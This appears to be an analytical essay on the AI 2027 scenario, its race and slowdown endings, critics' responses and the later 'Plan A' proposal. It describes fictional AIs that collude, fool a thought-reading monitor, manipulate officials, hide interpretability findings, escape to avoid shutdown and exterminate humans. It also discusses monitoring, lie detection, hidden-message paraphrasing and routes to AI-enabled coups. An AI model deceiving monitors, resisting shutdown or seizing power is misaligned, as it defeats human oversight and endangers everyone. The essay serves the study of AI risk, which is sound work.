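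OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitor it, but the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-5 also builds a tool that supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day.

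The AI Futures Project thinks the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and it does not assume that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Many officials in the scenario already believe that the AI is safe, and they also have China, voters and jobs to worry about.

Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup at this point, but people could still switch it off. It needs factories and weapons under its own control, and it gets them through the military rivalry. In 2028, it convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build new weapons and prepare for a nuclear first strike. It promises defences within months, and the commanders set aside their reluctance to remove humans from military decisions. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument. Both governments create special economic zones, exempt from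 the usual regulations, where AIs direct the building of factories. By the end of the year, the robot economy is producing a million robots a month.

The two AIs are already cooperating by then. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ, but each prefers a share of the future to risking war, so they agree to support each other against humans. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace. Each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that is supposed to want both nations to flourish.

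Neither government has to trust the other under this arrangement. International monitors watch as both countries convert their chips to Consensus-1. A country that tried to back out 30% of the way through would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's, so cheating becomes more dangerous with every chip converted. But this also means humans cannot reverse the process once it is far enough along, and Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs.

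Consensus-1 waits to turn on humans until it is sure it will succeed. Meanwhile, most diseases are cured, poverty ends, and people come to trust AI more, while robot factories spread until humans are in the way. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors. It keeps scans of the victims' brains and expands into the solar system.

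Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI takeover, finds this ending broadly realistic, but in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he expects a system like Agent-4 to escape from its data centres as a precaution against being shut down. He thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for economic and political help. More competition between governments would give such an AI more potential hosts. American officials in the story similarly fear that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign adversary.

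### What a lead is worth when the AI is misaligned

The United States leads throughout the race ending. It has more chips, rejects China's offer from a position of strength, and eventually gets a peace treaty, but its citizens die along with everyone else. Everyone would also die if DeepCent had led with an equally misaligned AI. The compromise in Consensus-1 might then favour DeepCent-2's goals over Agent-5's, but neither system's goals include human welfare.

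The case for racing therefore depends on how likely misalignment is. Suppose an AI built in a hurry has a 20% chance of being aligned, and a delay would double this to 40% but give China a 50% chance of taking the lead. If the United States races and wins, it has a 20% chance of controlling an aligned AI. If it delays, its chance is half of 40%, which is also 20%. The delay also leaves a 10% chance that China ends up with an aligned AI, so the risk that nobody controls the AI falls from 80% to 70%. If a hurried AI instead had a 95% chance of being aligned, the United States would lose far more by delaying than it could gain. OpenBrain's leaders behave as if they were in the second situation, although they cannot tell from their evidence which one they are in.

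A commenter quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* draws the same lesson, that who builds the first superintelligence matters less than whether it is aligned. Gyges replies that readers learn the opposite from the plot. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and only an American AI is ever aligned, so making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same goal. That is a fair complaint about the two endings together, but in the race ending alone, an American victory does not protect anyone.

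### Is China in this race?

AI 2027 assumes that China's leaders will want to reach superintelligence first and will merge the country's AI companies to do it. There was little public evidence of either when the scenario appeared. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely had found no substantial proof that China was racing to AGI. A debate published in April 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, also favoured the sceptics. Private companies were driving the work, and officials were concentrating on practical uses of AI. ChinaTalk warned that this could change.

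Harms doubts that China will suddenly "wake up", because governments and societies usually change their views gradually. He thinks China is content to stay slightly behind while it builds up its infrastructure and copies algorithms. He also doubts that it would sacrifice its spies to steal a model's weights by February 2027. But he considers it plausible that China will have started nationalising its AI companies by then, and the US could react to that much as it would to a theft.

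MIRI's writer nevertheless expects fiercer competition than AI 2027 depicts. Leading American companies are close together, and he thinks they will stay that way as researchers change jobs, publish results and talk at parties. He therefore rejects the idea that one company will lead by three months or more. Because the American effort would still be divided, he would not be surprised if a centralised China caught up or moved ahead by August 2027, using better algorithms to make up for its shortage of chips. In that case no company would have the two-month lead that OpenBrain is reluctant to give up, so he is pessimistic about anyone choosing to stop.

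In one real parallel with the plot, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competing model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training a model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3, but OpenAI's terms forbid using it to build competitors.

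Copying probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's progress, since the company has also found ways to train models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project cites DeepSeek's V3 model as an example of clever algorithms making up for a shortage of compute.

Distillation passes on only part of a model's ability, and only from models whose outputs the copier can obtain, whereas stealing the weights, as China does with Agent-2, gives the thief the whole model even if its owner has never released it. If American companies began keeping their best systems to themselves, as OpenBrain does, China could learn less through distillation just as the American lead became most valuable, and would have more reason to attempt a real theft. The accusation also fits Harms's picture of a fast follower at least as well as it fits a state-directed race, because companies have commercial reasons to copy a better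 product.

The scenario's dates for China may also be too early, even if its general picture is right. The authors estimated in July that AI progress had moved at 75% of the predicted pace. If politics has moved at the same rate, the merger of China's developers would not begin until around December 2026, and the theft would come in the autumn of 2027.

### Does the story feed the race?

Some critics worry that describing a race could help cause one. The AI Futures Project anticipated this worry in a footnote to the scenario, reproduced in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, where it denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass".

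Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, argues in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that good intentions are not enough. A prominent forecast by people with strong credentials changes what its readers do, she says, and a smooth story makes events seem inevitable. She wanted AI 2027 to show where people could intervene. Her interviewer draws a comparison with the early Cold War. People who assume that a rival country wants to escalate will read each of its actions as confirmation, and their responses can bring about the escalation they feared.

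According to Huang, Kokotajlo told her he did not expect the scenario to have much influence of that kind. He said policy recommendations would follow and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to act. Huang thinks he underrates his influence and should have published the recommendations with the scenario.

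Vice President Vance is the most important known reader. In an interview with Ross Douthat, he was unsure whether the United States could pause if AI were getting out of control. If it did, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Gyges takes this as proof that the scenario works as a warning about China and has failed to make a pause seem reasonable. A commenter replies that it is remarkable for a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable, and that Washington had been competing with China for more than a decade before AI 2027. The interview does not show what Vance believed before he read the scenario, so it cannot settle their disagreement. Vance does repeat the scenario's October argument against stopping alone, but he does not consider the joint pause that China offers in November.

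Harms agrees that people must not assume they have to race or that binding agreements are impossible. But he thinks forecasters should say what they believe, and he finds the race ending much more likely than the alternative. He hopes such stories will help people reach a shared understanding of why racing is a bad strategy.

Many Chinese reports on AI 2027 in the first few days left out DeepCent, the espionage and the rivalry with America, although readers in China could open the scenario's website without special software in April 2025. An article carried by Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news platforms, printed a timeline with every reference to China removed. A user of the video site Bilibili posted a subtitled interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, but included only the opening parts about forecasting and the intelligence explosion, not the later discussion of China and misalignment.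 These cuts probably reflect self-censorship, though editors or officials may have been involved in some of them.

Most of the Chinese posts had small audiences. The main exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views and discussed the rivalry openly. Many contributors objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist, and some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. A few responded by urging their government to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States.

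## The slowdown ending: who leads and who holds power

After the Oversight Committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain uses up its lead over DeepCent to build an AI whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but that control belongs to a committee of ten to twenty people whom nobody elected to that job.

### Giving up the lead and getting it back

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which its half a million copies exchange thoughts, so the copies have to write to each other in English. Many copies must invent new lies to protect old ones, and the safety team uses weaker models to collect these lies and train a lie detector on them. Several dozen outside specialists join the project, giving OpenBrain five times as much alignment expertise.

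The enlarged team takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolates them, and asks each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict each other. The team concludes that Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read a neural network's inner workings, but has hidden the method so that it can align its successor to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English instead of neuralese. Other software rewords this reasoning to disrupt hidden messages, and OpenBrain avoids rewarding reasoning that merely looks good. Safer-1 has had much the same training as Agent-4 and is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. This lets the team train a series of models in different ways, read their reasoning to find where each one departs from the Spec, and adjust the training. Safer-2 is the first model to have the intended goals.

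| System | Arrives | Progress multiplier | Aligned? | Who can follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 70x by October | No | No human |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20x | No | Humans |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About 70x | Yes | Humans |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | Yes, as far as tests show | Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | Yes, but humans cannot confirm it | Earlier AIs |

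Switching to Safer-1 slows OpenBrain's algorithmic progress from 70 times the ordinary rate to 20 times, so a month of work produces 20 months of ordinary progress instead of almost six years. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

OpenBrain recovers because it gets more chips. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make the five American companies trailing OpenBrain close their AGI projects and sell it most of their compute. Their leaders cooperate because they get a place in the merged project and do not trust OpenBrain's safety record. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. Since AIs now do all the research in both countries, brilliant Chinese engineers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. By February, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent-1.

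DeepCent has heard about Agent-4 and suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It needs an alignment method that takes almost no time and barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one, and the Chinese leadership, out of wishful thinking, orders DeepCent to use a method that does not work.

### The AIs' private bargain

China again wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and none of these happens. In February 2028, the US president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose".

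At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China suspects a trick but agrees to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. DeepCent-2 passes, but it has been running security in the data centres where the tests take place.

A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so they get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. The AIs enforce the bargain through Consensus-1, as in the race ending, and write a decoy peace treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

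In 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations name but is clearly under American control.

### Does it matter who leads?

In AI 2027, the leader's caution matters more clearly than its nationality or the size of its lead. Both endings have the same country ahead by the same two months with the same misaligned AI until the committee votes, and its decision determines whether people survive.

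Caution succeeds only because OpenBrain has its rivals' chips. It loses its entire lead in time within about two months, and without those chips it would have stayed level with DeepCent or fallen behind. DeepCent sees much the same danger but has no such advantage. Alignment takes about three months in the story, but if it took two years, a fivefold advantage in compute might not be enough. A large lead is also dangerous because it makes China consider war.

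The story offers little evidence about the effect of the leader's nationality, because it has no version in which a cautious China holds most of the chips. In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI is unsafe even though the company is American. Nationality does matter in the settlement, when the stronger side's AI divides up the future on its own country's behalf.

OpenBrain still races DeepCent in the slowdown ending, despite being more cautious. Before it builds Safer-4, some of its safety researchers ask for more time, because AIs wrote most of the safety case and nobody could detect a mistake afterwards. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

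### Who commands an aligned AI?

An aligned AI follows orders, but OpenBrain's Spec is vague about whose orders, and seems to put the company's leaders at the top. By November 2027, some of the people in charge are fantasising about taking over the world. Executives can justify this to themselves by saying that the president will seize the AIs if they don't act first, while the president can reason that no unelected executive should have such power. Some hold back out of conscience, others because their allies or the AIs might betray them. Safer-1's readable reasoning also helps prevent a takeover, because it would reveal a hidden loyalty to one person just as it reveals misalignment.

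The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives, including the heads of the merged companies, and five to ten government officials, including the president. Under its new formal rules, the full committee must approve changes to the Spec, and its orders outrank those of any individual. The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret.

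An appendix describes the power grabs these rules are meant to prevent. The simplest is a military coup. Plotters today need soldiers to obey them, but once drones and robots are stronger than human forces, they would need only the AIs to obey them. The AI Futures Project proposes testing military AIs thoroughly to ensure they would not assist a coup. In a real constitutional crisis, the AIs could follow their best interpretation of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers.

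Someone who controls a superintelligence could also take power through politics. A leader could replace subordinates with loyal AIs and get better strategic advice than any opponent, or let opponents use an AI that subtly misleads them. The result might still look like a democracy, with elections that the AIs rig or sway. Possible safeguards include giving many people access to the same abilities, publishing the principles that guide an AI's advice, and allowing the most powerful uses only when many people can observe them.

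To use either route, a person must first gain control of the AI. One way is secret loyalty. A chief executive and a few security staff could train an AI to serve them while it appears to serve everyone, then have it build successors with the same loyalty. Another way is formal command. A president might claim authority over military AIs as commander-in-chief, or the Spec might require the AI to obey the chief executive. The chief executive could then order the AI to make the next generation secretly loyal. The order would probably be legal, so an AI trained only to obey the law might comply. The committee's ban on unapproved changes to future AIs prohibits such an order.

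These rules restrain individual members much better than they restrain the committee as a whole. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both main parties equal access to the AI, partly from principle and partly because a member might expose any favouritism. But when the committee releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, it secretly instructs the model to improve people's opinion of AI.

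The AI Futures Project does not think this arrangement can last. People would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give it up or subvert democracy to keep it.

In the hopeful version, some members want power to be widely shared and alert Congress or the press. If the committee is split, the AIs do not all serve one side, so Congress can take control. Power may later return to the public. In the other version, ambitious members purge or buy off the rest. Some may also act out of fear that honest superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes. Safer-4's successors could give these members a nearly risk-free and even non-violent plan for taking power. The members could probably then hold power indefinitely, because a ruler with loyal AIs does not need human supporters.

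The AI Futures Project considers both outcomes plausible and gives no odds. It thinks the struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, before the public knew it had happened.

### How much luck the ending needs

In his MIRI review, Harms says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He doubts that the American or Chinese president would take misalignment as seriously as the ending depicts. He argues that both are used to managing people, so they would ask for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. He also expects any side that rolls back its models to be overtaken. If both sides paused, he says, enthusiasts would take the models to other countries, so only a global moratorium would work.

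Harms also has a technical objection to how OpenBrain develops Safer-2, which is by repeatedly rejecting models whose reasoning looks bad. He warns that selecting strongly for AIs that seem safe can produce AIs that are good at seeming safe, even if nobody directly trains the reasoning. He also does not believe the 2028 election would stay fair, because he would expect Donald Trump to seek a third term and use the AIs to win it.

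The AI Futures Project concedes that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and depends on luck and on virtuous people winning power struggles. It does not recommend this path, though it thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something similar. Lifland told AXRP that all the authors would agree the characters could not be very confident of success, because the race still left them too little time. The ending therefore shows what would have to go right but gives little indication of how likely that is.

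### The case against helping a good actor win

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to both endings. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are, even though it has cancer and ageing cured by 2029.

He starts with the biological attack in the race ending. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together that is a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. Defenders could also use AI to find software flaws before releasing code, and people could run personal AIs that warn them of manipulation. Even imperfect defences might deter a powerful AI if they created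 a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

Buterin says this can work only if local authorities control their own security and the leading AI can neither hack them all at once nor control what everyone reads. None of these conditions holds by 2030 in the race ending, because Consensus-1 runs both countries' infrastructure and has captured their politics. His proposals would have to take effect years earlier, before the world became dependent on one system. He admits they do not cover killer drones or mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

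If defence is possible, though, the usual argument for helping a well-meaning company or country win becomes much weaker. Its supporters assume that the leader will be able to crush everyone else, so it matters that the leader is good. Buterin replies that building up a single dominant AI also leaves everyone unprotected if that AI turns out to be misaligned. In the slowdown ending, humanity's survival depends indefinitely on one mind staying aligned. He would rather spread AI widely enough for others to keep up, but he calls his arguments speculative, and wider access would also help attackers.

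### Plan A: slowing down together

The AI Futures Project published its own alternative, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It describes "Plan A", under which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. They present the agreement as a recommendation, not a prediction, and call it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

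Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the countries would check on each other. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Customer records and the size of data centres would help them find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would move these chips into data centres that the other could monitor. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

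In the mid-2030s, AI development pauses once AIs are about as capable as top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside secure data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The pause can continue if they do not solve the problem, whereas OpenBrain had to build Safer-4 before its researchers were satisfied.

Plan A tries to prevent concentrated power by ensuring that nobody has a decisive lead. Companies publish their AI research, including how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they would share "everything but the model weights". Dozens of companies in several countries can then catch up, and outside experts can look for hidden loyalties. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo concedes that openness alone would not stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. The plan also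 gives citizens a dividend, so that people who lose their jobs keep some economic power, and honest AI advisers, to help voters notice when they are losing influence.

Buterin welcomed these changes. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Buterin says the plan concentrates power less than earlier proposals for a pause. He is still unsure whether superintelligence is close enough to justify the plan.

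Much of the criticism concerns what happens if someone breaks the agreement. While research is paused, the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a year-long explosion would shrink to about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

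Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada, where the rival can destroy them without attacking the other's homeland. Their chips also stop working if the rival stops sending permission. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres and much of its economy in return. The fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear strikes would here discourage a government from punishing a cheat. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan overall, but would prefer to limit chips first and let software improve slowly.

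In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries, not just convenient locations, and that vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to strike first or during a false alarm.

Others doubt that the governments would sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. China might also see no need for a deal if it believes it can close a gap of about eight months. If the whole economy runs on AI in monitored data centres, governments could see almost everything people do. One of the plan's authors replied that a better procedure would be welcome, that whichever country is behind has more reason to sign, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI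 in secret.

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. That dependence would weaken the argument against pausing alone that OpenBrain's defenders make in October 2027. But by that point in the story, China has stolen Agent-2 and largely automated its own research, so an American slowdown would have to begin earlier to have the effect Kokotajlo expects.
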